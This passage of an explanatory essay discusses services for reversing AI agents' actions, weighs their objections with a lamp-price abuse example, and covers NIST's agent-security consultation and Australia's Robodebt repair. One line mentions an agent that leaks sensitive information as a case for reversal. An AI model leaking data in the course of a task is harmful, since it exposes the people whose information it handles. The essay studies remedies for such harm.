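The third use looks the most practical because both sides agree to the reversal before they trade. This avoids Quoine's problem in Singapore, where it cancelled trades without a contractual right to do so. The first use is more doubtful than it sounds because Chan and colleagues' example is an agent that leaks sensitive information.

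There are serious objections, most of which Chan and colleagues raise themselves:

- **Harm to people who relied on the action.** A merchant can't plan its stock if customers' agents can cancel at any time. By the time a reversal arrives, it may have shipped the goods or turned away another buyer.
- **The cost of checking requests.** A person or an AI system has to examine each one. A faulty model version may affect thousands of deployers, whose requests would all arrive together.
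- **Carelessness.** If reversal is easy, developers and users have less reason to supervise their agents, and whoever runs the reversal service pays for their mistakes.
- **Abuse.** Chan and colleagues leave this as an open question.

One suggested remedy for carelessness is insurance, with users paying a premium or part of the cost of each reversal. This wouldn't necessarily prevent abuse. Suppose a company buys 500 lamps at $40 each, and a week later the price falls to $30. The company could falsely claim that its agent malfunctioned, cancel the order, and save $5,000 by buying the lamps again. If a reversal costs 10% of the order, or $2,000, the company still comes out $3,000 ahead. The seller can't disprove the claim without seeing the buyer's logs, so a reversal service would need to require evidence from those logs and set a short deadline for claims, as well as charge a fee.

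Merchants have little reason to offer reversals voluntarily, so Chan and colleagues think governments may have to require them, as US law does for disputed credit card charges. Perez describes how weak voluntary cooperation can be, using the example of the Conficker worm, which began spreading in late 2008. Security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but a participant recalled that the group couldn't force its members to do anything because they would have left.

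In January 2026, NIST, the US standards body, requested public comments on the security of AI agents. It asked, among other things, how far deployers already use methods to undo or roll back an agent's unwanted actions. The request created no duty to provide such methods. NIST's voluntary 2023 risk management framework also has a provision on disengaging or deactivating AI systems, which is a way to stop further harm.

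### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how slow repair can be even when one organisation has the information, the access and the money. From 2015, the government used a fixed calculation, not an AI agent, to find people it thought had received too much in benefits.

The calculation took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The system averaged her A$13,000 over the whole year, which gave A$500 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. It then sent her a debt notice unless she could prove that figure wrong.

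Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this method might be unlawful. From 2017, a tribunal found several of these debts invalid, but each decision helped only the person who brought the case, and the scheme continued. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone. Days later, a federal court set aside the debt of one claimant, Deanna Amato. Perez counts this order among his court-ordered stops.

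Withdrawing the method left the existing debts in place. In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund what people had paid, and refunds began that July. In June 2021 a judge approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The government agreed to return that money, drop the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs.

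The refunds were relatively simple because the government had records of who had paid and how much, but it had no such record of who had borrowed money, sold belongings or become ill under the pressure. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of two men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. In September 2025, almost six years after withdrawing the method, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.
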